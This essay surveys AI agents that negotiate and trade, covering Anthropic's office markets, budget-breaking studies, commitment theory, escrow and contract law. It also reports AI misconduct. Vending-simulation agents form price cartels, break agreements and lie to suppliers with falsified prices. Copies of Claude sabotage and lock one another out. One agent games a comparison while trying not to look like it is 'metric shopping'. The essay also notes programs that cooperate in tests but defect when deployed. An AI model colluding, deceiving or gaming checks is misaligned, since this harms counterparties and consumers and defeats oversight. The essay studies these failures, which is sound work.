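Anthropic designed a sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), with more controls, in which it could measure an agent's knowledge of its principal separately from its trading. Employees at six offices (201 people, according to *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article in the Swedish business newspaper Realtid) each brought in a book to give away. Each employee chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read, and then an agent went onto an open trading floor to swap their book for one they would enjoy.

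Participants also ranked ten books themselves, and Anthropic compared their rankings with their agents'. The agent and its principal ranked the same book higher in 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation. A perfect score may be impossible, since people who rank books they haven't read might order them differently a week later.

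The agents traded well with the information they had. According to Anthropic, the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the participants. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are dividing a sea novel, a biography and a cookbook, and each gets 3 points for their first choice, 2 for their second and 1 for their third. Ana most wants the novel, Ben the biography and Cleo the cookbook, so the best division is worth 9 points. But Ana's agent wrongly lists the biography as her first choice, and Ben's agent wrongly lists the novel as his. The agents quickly agree to give Ana the biography, Ben the novel and Cleo the cookbook. This gives everyone their first choice according to the agents' lists, but Ana and Ben actually get their second choices, so the division is worth 7 points.

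A better bargainer couldn't recover the missing 2 points, because a tougher agent would only be more certain to bring Ana the wrong book. Bargaining theory leaves this problem out because it assumes that each side at least knows its own values. When an agent bargains for a principal, the principal also has private information that the agent lacks, and both would gain if the principal revealed it.

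A longer interview with the principal would help, as would access to the principal's past purchases, though an agent with more information about its principal could also reveal more if an opponent used prompt injection. The agent could also stop to ask the principal questions during the talks. All three remedies require the principal to supply more information, either before or during the bargaining.

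Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model mattered more. It told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also make sure everybody got a book they liked. According to Realtid, the ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while switching from Haiku to Opus improved results by about 0.12.

Part of the 0.02 may reflect deliberate choices rather than failure. The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями* reports that the cooperative agents, following their instructions, sometimes knowingly accepted a worse swap so that every participant would get a book. The people they represented may not all have agreed to that sacrifice, though among colleagues many perhaps would have.

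### Overspending and selling at a loss

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested agents in a more directly competitive setting than either of Anthropic's markets. Every dollar the buyer saved came from the seller. The researchers collected 100 real products, including electronic devices, vehicles and houses, and used 50 of them in the tests. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which the researchers estimated with a language model. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no sensible deal existed, so the right move was to walk away.

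Nine models played both roles against one another for up to 30 rounds. They included o3 and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, DeepSeek-R1, and two small Qwen models. All nine date from spring 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them, so the figures are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does now.

Agents with firm instructions to stay within a limit sometimes broke it. Among buyers, Qwen2.5-7B went over budget most often, 11.8% of the time, followed by GPT-3.5 at 6.3%. The same two models also broke their limits most often as sellers, accepting prices below cost in 7.9% and 5.8% of cases. Better bargainers did not always follow their instructions more closely. The best bargainer overall, o3, overspent 2.7% of the time, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini did so only 0.4% of the time, though GPT-4o-mini also closed fewer deals.

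These errors are the easiest to prevent, because ordinary code can compare a price with a limit and block the payment. Stronger models also seem to make fewer of them, since the best models of late 2025 made almost no deals at a loss.

When the budget was 20% above the retail price, four of the nine models sometimes paid more than the retail price. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues read, the seller had often asked for the buyer's budget early on, and the buyer had disclosed it. The seller then aimed for that figure. Checking that the buyer stayed within budget would not catch this problem.

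Buyers with larger budgets also haggled less. Their average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the largest budget than at the smallest. Part of that gap may arise because a buyer that sticks to a budget below the retail price can buy only at a discount. But the researchers had told every buyer to get the lowest price it could, and those with ample budgets tended to take the first price they could afford. Someone who tells an agent it can spend "up to 500" because she wants to be sure of getting a washing machine may therefore pay more than she needs to.

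At the other extreme, some weak buyers with low budgets kept asking for a lower price after the seller had made its final offer, until they reached the 30-round limit.

### The price of a weaker agent

Zhu and colleagues also estimated what it costs to have the weaker agent. They used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and compared prices in 39 cases where every pairing had reached a deal. Weak buyers facing the strong seller paid 1% to 2% more than the strong buyer did. Weak sellers facing the strong buyer received 7% to 14% less than the strong seller did.

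For a seller, a 14% lower price can cut profit by far more than 14%. If an item costs 80 and a strong agent sells it for 94, the profit is 14. If the price is 14% lower, the profit is less than 1.

In the product tests, the choice of model affected sellers' results much more than buyers'. In Project Deal, the stronger model was worth about the same in both roles. Only the seller knew the cost in the product tests, and talks began from a retail price that the seller had to defend. A weak seller can give away its whole margin, while a weak buyer who pays the retail price only misses a possible discount.

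### Who gains when everyone has an agent?

Vaccaro, who studied the MIT competition, told the *Financial Times* that powerful models could give negotiating skill to people who couldn't afford a representative, according to Realtid. She also said that the gap could widen if the strongest agents went mainly to those with the most resources. *Virtual Agent Economies*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, lists greater inequality among the risks of a market in which agents trade with little human oversight.

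A weak agent can get its user a worse deal than a strong agent would, and still a better one than the user would get without haggling. Anthropic compared people with weak agents to people with strong ones, but somebody who never haggles should compare a weak agent with none. In Zhu and colleagues' 39 cases, GPT-3.5 got an average of 3.0% off the retail price from the strong seller, and DeepSeek-R1 got 6.1%. A customer who didn't haggle would have paid the full retail price.

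That gain lasts only while retail prices stay the same. A shop that expects most customers to send an agent can raise its prices to leave room for the discounts, and customers without an agent would then pay more. Firms in some trades already charge passive customers more. *Les agents IA qui négocient vos factures pourraient coûter des milliards* (Loupia, 2026) describes personal agents in the United States that search their users' bank statements for forgotten subscriptions and then haggle with customer services, at the expense of insurers and telephone companies that had profited from customers' inertia.

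If both sides haggling over the price of a used car pay for better models, the price may end up about the same, though both have spent more on their agents. The argument against expensive agents is weaker for a deal with several issues, such as a depot lease, because better agents may also find trades that benefit both sides.

Zhu and colleagues worry most about shoppers who run a small model on their phone while large merchants run a powerful one in a data centre. Each buyer's loss would be small, perhaps 2%, but it would recur with every purchase and always favour the merchant. If people notice as little as the office market suggests, the loss would also be hard to spot.

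Market rules can reduce the advantage of skilled agents. An agent can't gain by persuading the other side if the price is fixed or an arbiter like Cognizant's is used. Tomašev and colleagues consider auctions as a fair way to divide resources. Anthropic has suggested certifying agents, much as brokers must pass an exam.

An agent that gets a poor price can also serve a busy person well. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for agents to depend partly on how users weigh the quality of a decision against the effort an agent saves them. Someone who dislikes haggling might happily accept $3 less on a $20 sale to avoid an evening of messages, which would be a reasonable choice if she knew how much she was giving up.

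### How often is the other side a machine?

There seems to be no public count of commercial negotiations with an agent on each side. Available reports suggest that such negotiations are still rare, and that agents mostly deal with people or ordinary shops.

L'ADN's *Le commerce face aux agents IA*, citing reporting by John Herrman in *New York Magazine*, describes plumbers, pastry chefs and karaoke managers who receive a stream of requests for quotes, bookings and orders from Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. A human has to decide how to answer them. L'ADN adds that such cases are still a minority. The head of Rec, a sports-booking platform, guesses that agents might eventually start up to half of all bookings for tennis and pickleball courts, but booking at a listed price involves no bargaining either.

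The customer services in Loupia's article are another likely place for two machines to meet, since many firms have already automated them. But Loupia mentions an agent haggling with a French operator's AI only as a possibility.

Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access* reports on a test by Dentsu, an advertising agency, around Black Friday. Dentsu gave Muse and Dot, an agent from OpenAI, access to a credit card and had them shop at Walmart, Target, Best Buy and Amazon. They placed 22 orders totaling $1,845.64. When nobody had told it which brand to buy, Muse considered only a single brand in eight cases out of ten. It also waited for Black Friday and paid $14.32 more than it would have in the middle of that week. The bank flagged four of the purchases as possible fraud, and a person had to clear them.

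Andreessen Horowitz's *Welcome to the B2A Economy* found similarly short lists in more than 11,000 test runs with four agents. Muse almost always began with Meta's own catalogue, and when it went on to browse the web, it looked at an average of three product pages. The firm invests in technology companies and has an interest in this market, so its account may be flattering. But if Muse does begin there, its principal has reason to ask whether it is looking for the best deal, because skill at bargaining is of little use if the company that supplies the agent has already narrowed the choice.

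Some sellers don't want to deal with agents. One retailer in Dentsu's test blocked all 158 of the agents' requests, and another let through three out of nearly 150. Amazon went to court to keep out Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity that could shop for its users. According to L'ADN, Amazon won a temporary injunction in March 2026 and lost it on appeal in August. Walmart has instead built a gateway for agents, so there is software on both sides of the sale, though it apparently doesn't haggle.

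People can be difficult opponents for an agent. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's office, and employees talked it into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. A company that lets an agent set prices for the public should expect customers to try the same.

Cognizant wrote in September 2026 that systems in which agents complete transactions themselves are "not practical yet", partly because people don't trust agents to negotiate binding prices. It was presenting its arbiter as the alternative, so it had a reason to stress the difficulty, but its view fits the other reports.

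Announcements of a first deal between machines don't change this picture much. The best known came in 2023 from Luminance, which sells the software, and described a demonstration that still needed a human signature. A deal would be evidence of commercial use only if the two companies' agents were run separately and the terms bound both companies without anyone accepting them afterwards. Project Deal comes close, because real goods changed hands on terms that nobody had approved, but one company employed everyone the agents represented, supplied all the agents and ran the market.

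## What makes a machine's promise binding?

The employees in Anthropic's office market met afterwards and handed over what their agents had sold. Two competing delivery companies have more reason to break a deal. Suppose their fleets now share the depot, and each has promised to leave half the early-morning bays clear for the other. Every morning, each agent decides whether to keep the promise (cooperate) or send extra vans into the other fleet's bays (defect). The first fleet's payoff is listed before the second's.

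| | Second fleet cooperates | Second fleet defects |
|---|---|---|
| First fleet cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First fleet defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. If the second fleet cooperates, the first gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Each fleet therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1, although both would have got 3 by cooperating.

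The promise changes none of these payoffs, so it is cheap talk. It becomes a commitment, which its maker can't profit by breaking, only if something changes what a fleet gets by defecting or lets each agent make its choice depend on the other's.

### Meeting again tomorrow

If the fleets meet every morning, a fleet that defects today can lose tomorrow's cooperation. Let w be the weight an agent gives to tomorrow's payoff compared with today's. It combines the agent's patience with the chance of another round.

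Suppose the second fleet follows a strategy called grim trigger, which means that it cooperates until the first fleet defects and then defects forever. If the first fleet always cooperates, it gets 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3 / (1 − w). If it defects, it gets 5 today and 1 on every later day, or 5 + w / (1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5 × (1 − w) + w, which means w ≥ 1/2.

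Milder punishments work only if the agents are more patient. Under tit-for-tat, an agent cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. The first fleet could defect and cooperate on alternate days against such an agent, getting 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. That beats steady cooperation unless w is at least 2/3.

Grim trigger also punishes accidents. If each fleet has a 1% chance each morning of blocking the wrong bay by mistake, cooperation will last about 50 days on average and then end for good. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) had language models play against fixed strategies, including a generous tit-for-tat that overlooks 10% of defections.

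A known end date is a bigger problem. On the last day of a one-year lease, neither fleet has any future cooperation to lose, so both break their promises. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate the day before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, back to the first. This reasoning fails if neither fleet knows which day will be the last.

### New names, copies and the off switch

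All this assumes that the agent that defects today is the one that suffers tomorrow. But an agent can change its identity much more easily than a shopkeeper can. If it can defect, take a new name and find a partner who trusts newcomers, it gets 5 every day instead of 3. To make this unprofitable, taking a new name would have to reduce the agent's payoff by more than 2. Partners can cause that loss by treating every newcomer badly for a while, but this also hurts honest newcomers.

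Copying has a similar effect. A company could run 50 copies of one agent and have each cheat a different partner once. Each partner then refuses to deal with the copy that cheated it, but the refusal has no effect because that copy would not have returned.

If an agent might be switched off and has only a 40% chance of still running next week, the weight it gives next week's payoffs can't exceed 0.4, which is too low for cooperation in this game. Most of these problems go away if partners punish the company instead of the agent, because the company will still want a depot after it has replaced its software. But the partners have to know which company an agent represents and tell each other when the agent cheats.

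Language-model agents don't always behave as these calculations suggest. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents tended to cooperate when their prompts covered several rounds and described a game in which both sides could gain, but the results depended on the prompt and the model. An agent that cooperates because of its prompt's wording has not made a commitment, since different wording might change its behaviour.

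Models also differ widely in how they behave when nothing enforces their promises. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents chose how many of 20 tokens to contribute to a group. With no manager and no communication, Claude cooperated in every case, DeepSeek in 64% of cases, Grok in 16% and Qwen never. When the agents could talk, Qwen made 143 explicit promises and broke 13.3% of them, about ten times the rate of any other model. Grok also contributed little, but the paper puts its rate of deception at only 0.9%, which makes it easier for a partner to plan around than an agent that breaks its promises more often.

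### Truces between vending machines

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, published a longer test in July 2026. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on a simulated San Francisco street for a year and could email each other under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times (2026), Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 reportedly broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one.

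*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs' own account from September, reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games, which are contests between models. This makes the count of 11 harder to interpret, because it is a total rather than a rate, and an agent that joins more agreements has more of them to break.

The agents met daily for a simulated year, so the future should have had enough weight to sustain a truce for most of that time. But repetition only makes lasting cooperation possible. Constant defection is also an equilibrium, since an agent that expects its rivals to undercut it does best to undercut them. The agents also had no way to make a rival pay for breaking its word except to cut their own prices. (Customers, at least, gain when a price-fixing agreement fails.)

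Breaking agreements wasn't necessarily profitable, either. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists Opus 5's average balance of $11,182 as its score in the solo version of the test, where it has no rivals to make truces with. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* and Vending Times both present the figure as the result of this competition.

The newer models that Andon Labs tested in September behaved differently, though not always better. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, but it still lied to suppliers. In one case it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol sold stock that it had promised to withdraw. GPT-6 Astra never lied and made the most money of any model in the solo test, so a model can score well without lying.

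### Programs that read each other

Repetition works through the threat of later retaliation. If each program can read the other's code before it acts, the two can cooperate even in a single round. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the idea to work by McAfee in 1984 and Rubinstein in 1998. Moshe Tennenholtz developed it in 2004 under the name "program equilibrium".

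In Tennenholtz's version, each company submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither company could do better by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative example is a program now called CliqueBot. It compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical and otherwise defects. If both fleets submit it, each gets 3. Neither fleet gains by switching to another program, because the texts would no longer match, the other fleet's CliqueBot would defect, and the fleet that switched would get at most 1.

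CliqueBot is a poor basis for deals between companies that write their own software, because one extra space in either program's code ends cooperation, even if the two programs would always do the same thing.

In 2014 Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and colleagues described programs that check how another program will behave instead of how its code is written. Their FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If its logic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

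When two FairBots meet, each succeeds in proving that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. This result is surprising because a FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will, so each proof seems to depend on the other.

1. Let S be the statement "both programs cooperate", and suppose that S has a proof.
2. That proof also shows that the second program cooperates, so the first program's search succeeds and it cooperates. The second program's search succeeds in the same way.
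3. So if S has a proof, S is true. The programs' own logic can establish this, because it follows from their source code.
4. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 states that if a system of this kind can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S.
5. So S does have a proof. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

The fourth step is surprising. Löb showed that such a system can prove the seemingly harmless claim "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove.

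Barasz and colleagues put no limit on the length of a proof. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell showed in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) that the result can survive a limit. If the limit is high enough, a program that defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation will cooperate with its own copy. By the same reasoning, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection will defect against its own copy, even though its rule sounds friendlier. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when the two programs meet, the first defects and the second cooperates, so the second gets the worst payoff in the game.

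FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, although it could defect and get 5 without risk. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects.

A program can also simulate its opponent instead of proving things about it. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes Caspar Oesterheld's remedy. With a small probability e, the program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies its move. Eventually one of the nested programs cooperates without starting another simulation, and the chain ends.

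Against this program, a fleet that always defects gets 5 with probability e and 1 the rest of the time. Its average is 1 + 4e, which is no better than 3 if e is at most 1/2. The chance of another simulation, 1 − e, must therefore be at least 1/2, the same condition the weight of the future had to meet in the repeated game. Oesterheld proved that the two kinds of game correspond more generally. With three players, each simulation can start two more, so the number of simulations can grow without end when e is small.

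### When the program is a language model

The fleets' agents run on language models, and nobody can tell from a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, what it will do with the bays on a given day, let alone prove it. Publishing the weights would therefore not let others check an agent's promise, as publishing CliqueBot's code does. The company may also keep the weights secret, change the prompt or use another model when the day comes.

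Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each company can always change what its program does without changing what the other side sees, the only stable outcomes in which neither side acts at random are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both fleets therefore defect. Their example is a program that others can only test from outside. If the test cases differ from real ones, a company can submit a program that cooperates in every test and defects at the depot.

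In an experiment with eight simple programs that could see each other only partly, more transparency generally led to more cooperation, with exceptions when there was very little transparency. So the fleets may gain something even from imperfect information about each other's agents. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests a very weak signal, a percentage telling each agent how similar the other's answers on a benchmark test were to its own. The paper concludes that such signals can induce cooperation. But similar answers on a test don't stop an agent's owner from instructing it to defect.

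A more promising approach is to have the language model write a short program that makes the decision and that the other side can read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such programs. They showed models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and revealing class names removed, and 84% with every name in the code replaced by a meaningless string.

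That accuracy is good, but CliqueBot never misjudges whether two texts match. A model that is wrong about one program in eight will sometimes cooperate with a cheat and sometimes punish an honest partner. A bargainer also has to predict how a program will behave towards the bargainer's own program, which is harder than the question the model was asked. Newer models probably read code better.

The two researchers then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play each other, using the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. After every ten rounds, the agents saw each other's code and wrote new programs. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. But the programs read each other's code mostly at the start, and the agents soon switched to versions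 of tit-for-tat, which respond to the opponent's past moves rather than its code. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repeated play.

The researchers calculated which kind of agent would spread if agents imitated the more successful kinds. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on which were more common at the start. In a second game, where agents collected coins on a grid, the purely self-interested agents took over.

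According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), a 2013 tournament gave each competing program its opponent's code, but analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. In the paper's own game, players publish their strategies and a language model carries them out. The paper finds that when agents can read the other side's policy, those that would otherwise defect will cooperate conditionally.

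In that design, a language model carries out the published text, so an agent can't publish one policy and follow another, but both sides have to trust the model. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) likewise uses language models as "approximate interpreters" of code, which can misread a condition or follow a prompt injection hidden in the code. For the fleets, somebody would also have to make sure that the program they published was the one controlling the depot gate.

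### Deposits and smart contracts

Escrow changes the payoffs directly. Each fleet deposits money with a neutral party and loses that money if it defects. Defecting gains a fleet 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, so any deposit above 2 makes cooperation the better choice in both cases. If a fleet could cheat for ten days before anybody noticed, the deposit would have to exceed 20.

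A smart contract is a program that holds a deposit and releases it under fixed conditions. It usually runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain so that no single owner can alter it. Nick Szabo, who coined the term in the 1990s, called the vending machine a primitive ancestor because it holds the goods until it receives the coins.

Smart contracts work best when everything the parties owe each other is recorded on the same ledger. If two agents are swapping digital tokens, the program can make both transfers or neither, so no promise is necessary. But the ledger has no record of whether a van was in the wrong bay at six this morning. Somebody has to report it, and engineers call the source of the report an oracle.

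If the first fleet owns the camera at the gate, it controls the oracle. Using several independent reporters and accepting the majority's answer makes lying harder, but a fleet that stands to lose a deposit of 10,000 would still profit from bribing two of the three reporters with 2,000 each. The parties must also decide who receives a forfeited deposit. If it goes to the other fleet, that fleet gains by reporting violations that never happened.

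Some promises are too vague for any sensor to check. A camera can count vans, but it can't determine whether the second fleet made "reasonable efforts" to keep the loading area clear. The fleets could leave such terms out of the smart contract or name a person whose judgement on them is binding.

The program may also contain errors that its users don't regard as part of the deal. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, and drained about 3.6 million ether. The code allowed the withdrawals, but people outside the contract decided whether they would count. Most of Ethereum's users adopted an altered version of the ledger that returned the money, while a minority kept the original.

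Deposits also tie up money, so a small courier that is willing to keep its word for a year might be unable to lock away enough to prove it.

### Who is bound when two programs agree?

Contract law lets companies make binding promises without a deposit, because a court can make a company pay compensation if it breaks one. If the first fleet defects while the second cooperates, the second gets 0 instead of 3. Paying 3 in compensation leaves the first with 2, less than the 3 it would have got by cooperating. Ignoring legal costs, this deters defection only if the chance that the first fleet has to pay is above two thirds. For a dispute worth 75 a day with a company in another country, that chance may well be lower.

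A court must first decide whether a contract exists and whom it binds. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every U.S. state except New York has adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or looked at the terms. The official commentary treats the program as a tool, so its user is bound much as if he had sent the offer himself. Ordinary contract law still determines what the terms mean.

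The Act gives people more protection from errors than it gives programs. Under section 10, someone who types 100 instead of 10 in an order to a program can cancel if the program gave them no chance to correct the error, they report it promptly, and they haven't used the goods. This right doesn't apply between two agents. If their principals had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, such as repeating every price back, and only one principal followed it, that principal can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. Otherwise the ordinary law of mistake applies.

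UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 that addresses unexpected behaviour more directly. A model law is a text for countries to enact and has no force until they do. Under this one, the parties can agree on whose action a system's output counts as. If they haven't, it counts as the action of the person who used the system for that purpose, and that person can't disown it merely because it was unexpected.

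An optional article softens this rule. Suppose the first fleet's agent malfunctions and offers 750 a day for the bays instead of 75. The second fleet can't rely on the offer if the first fleet couldn't reasonably have expected it and the second knew, or should have known, that the first didn't expect it. The whole depot costs only 140 a day, so the second fleet would have a hard time claiming ignorance. If the agent had mistakenly offered 85, the first fleet would probably have to pay it.

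But it is unclear what the second fleet "knew" if its agent accepted the offer within a second and nobody was watching. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through a program. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off its supply of market prices, so most of the usual offers disappeared. B2C2's program, also short of data, fell back on a price its programmer had set in advance, 10 bitcoin for one ether, which was about 250 times the market price. Quoine's system was automatically closing the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade, and it bought about 309 ether for them at about that price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

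The majority held that the trades were valid contracts and that Quoine had broken its own terms by reversing them. Because the programs only did what their programmers had programmed them to do, the judges looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and intended, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the extreme price mainly to protect B2C2 when data was missing. The majority found that he hadn't chosen it knowing that only somebody making a mistake would accept it, or to exploit such a mistake. Jonathan Mance, a former British Supreme Court judge, dissented. He thought that any reasonable trader who had seen the trades would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong, and that B2C2 should not have kept the profit.

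The majority's test is hard to apply to a language-model agent, because no programmer chose the price it offers, and the person who wrote its prompt may have thought of nothing more specific than "get us a good deal". The trial judge had said that the law would probably have to develop for systems that could be said to have minds of their own. Mance's approach would be easier to apply, because a court could ask what a sensible person would have made of the offer without looking for an intention inside the software, but traders would then be less sure that their contracts would stand.

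All three sets of rules attribute the promise to a person or company, not the machine. That avoids the problem of copies and new names, provided the other side can find out who the principal is. Whether an agent binds its principal when it exceeds its mandate is a separate question of authority. The law also enforces only lawful promises, so few courts would enforce a price-fixing agreement between two vending companies.

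### Commitments that make threats believable

The tools that make promises credible also make threats credible. The second company could make its threat to undercut the first's prices binding by using a program that is certain to start a price war if the talks fail and that nobody can stop. The second company would then get 25 of the 40 saved.

Readable code allows this too. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* notes that programs that read each other can sustain any feasible division that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself, including very unequal divisions. Suppose the first fleet publishes a program that cooperates 40% of the time with any program that always cooperates with it, and defects against all others. If the second fleet always cooperates, it gets 3 in 40% of the rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of 1.2. If it doesn't, it gets 1 at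 most. So it does better to cooperate, and the first fleet then averages 4.2.

The second fleet could publish the same program. Neither program would then always cooperate, so both would defect and each fleet would get 1. Each company would like to commit first and leave the other to adjust, so both have a reason to commit before they know enough to make a reasonable demand.

In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a partial remedy called a safe Pareto improvement. The principals together change their agents' instructions in a way that leaves no principal worse off, and may leave some better off, whatever the agents would have done under the original instructions. The principals therefore don't have to predict how the agents will bargain.

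Suppose each fleet's agent can demand either 24 of the 40 or only 16. If one demands 24 and the other 16, each gets what it demanded. If both demand 16, they split the rest and get 20 each. If both demand 24, the companies are committed to a price war that costs each of them 15. The companies could agree to cancel the war and go without a deal, for a gain of 0. But if the agents know that a clash no longer loses money, they will risk one more often. Oesterheld and Conitzer propose cancelling the war but instructing the agents to bargain as if it would still happen.

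Game theory gives exact figures if each agent chooses its demand at random, with probabilities that leave the other no better choice.

| If both demand 24 | Cost of a clash in the agents' instructions | Chance of a clash | Average gain per fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price war | 15 | 1.3% | 19.5 |
| No deal, no war | 0 | 4.0% | 19.2 |
| No deal, no war | 15 | 1.3% | 19.7 |

Simply cancelling the war makes both fleets slightly worse off because the agents clash three times as often, but keeping the old cost in their instructions makes both better off. The improvement is "safe" because it doesn't depend on these percentages. If the agents never clash, nothing changes, and if they do clash, each company saves 15.

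This needs its own commitment, because once the war is off, the first company could secretly tell its agent that it loses nothing in a clash. The agent would then always demand 24, raising the company's average gain to 21.3 against an unsuspecting opponent. Each company must therefore be able to check the other's instructions, which is difficult for the same reasons that language models are hard to trust.

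Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that agents play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels, but a language model might play them differently. An agent told to treat a harmless outcome as a disaster may bargain less carefully than one facing a real disaster. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, under some assumptions about how the agents play, such improvements are computationally hard to find. If there are several, the companies may disagree about which one to adopt.

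Even when a safe Pareto improvement works, it reduces the damage from failed threats but leaves successful threats just as profitable. If the second company would have won 25 of the 40 by threatening a price war, it still gets 25 after the companies agree to replace the war with something milder, and the first company still gets 15.

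## Do agents reach agreements that nobody asked for?

In Andon Labs' vending simulation, agents formed price cartels that no shopper would have asked for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats this kind of collusion as one of three ways in which groups of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to act together. In conflict, their goals differ and they reach an outcome that isn't Pareto efficient. In collusion, they cooperate when people want them to compete. Conflict is a broad category that includes even the friendly depot deal in which each fleet kept a spare van. Agents can make unwanted agreements in all three situations.

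### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Agents that follow different conventions can fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained one GPT-3.5 model on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in only 2.

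Agents that can talk can usually agree on a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, but they can also talk each other into a mistake. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, but facts known to only one agent should have reversed the decision. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 voted for the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, even though a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

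The fleets' agents could fail in the same way. Suppose only the second fleet's agent has the information that the council is about to close the road to the depot. If it mentions this only once, the two agents may sign a lease that neither company wants.

### Three agents and one program

For its test of conflict, Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). The tasks were incompatible, and at first no agent knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and watched each episode for four hours.

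With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to fight. They stopped each other's software, locked each other out and disguised their own programs. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test, ended by force or never reached a settlement. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce. A reader's summary, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, puts Sonnet 5 second to Mythos 5 in truces.

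The truce rate overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some episodes one agent had already won by force before it backed down. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict in writing and asked for a person to step in, though Anthropic doesn't report how often they made that request.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents ended up with a more elaborate deal, agreeing to compare versions of the program in all three languages and keep the one that performed best. The agent with the Rust task had worked out beforehand that Rust would probably win, and reminded itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents gave up their tasks after losing the comparison.

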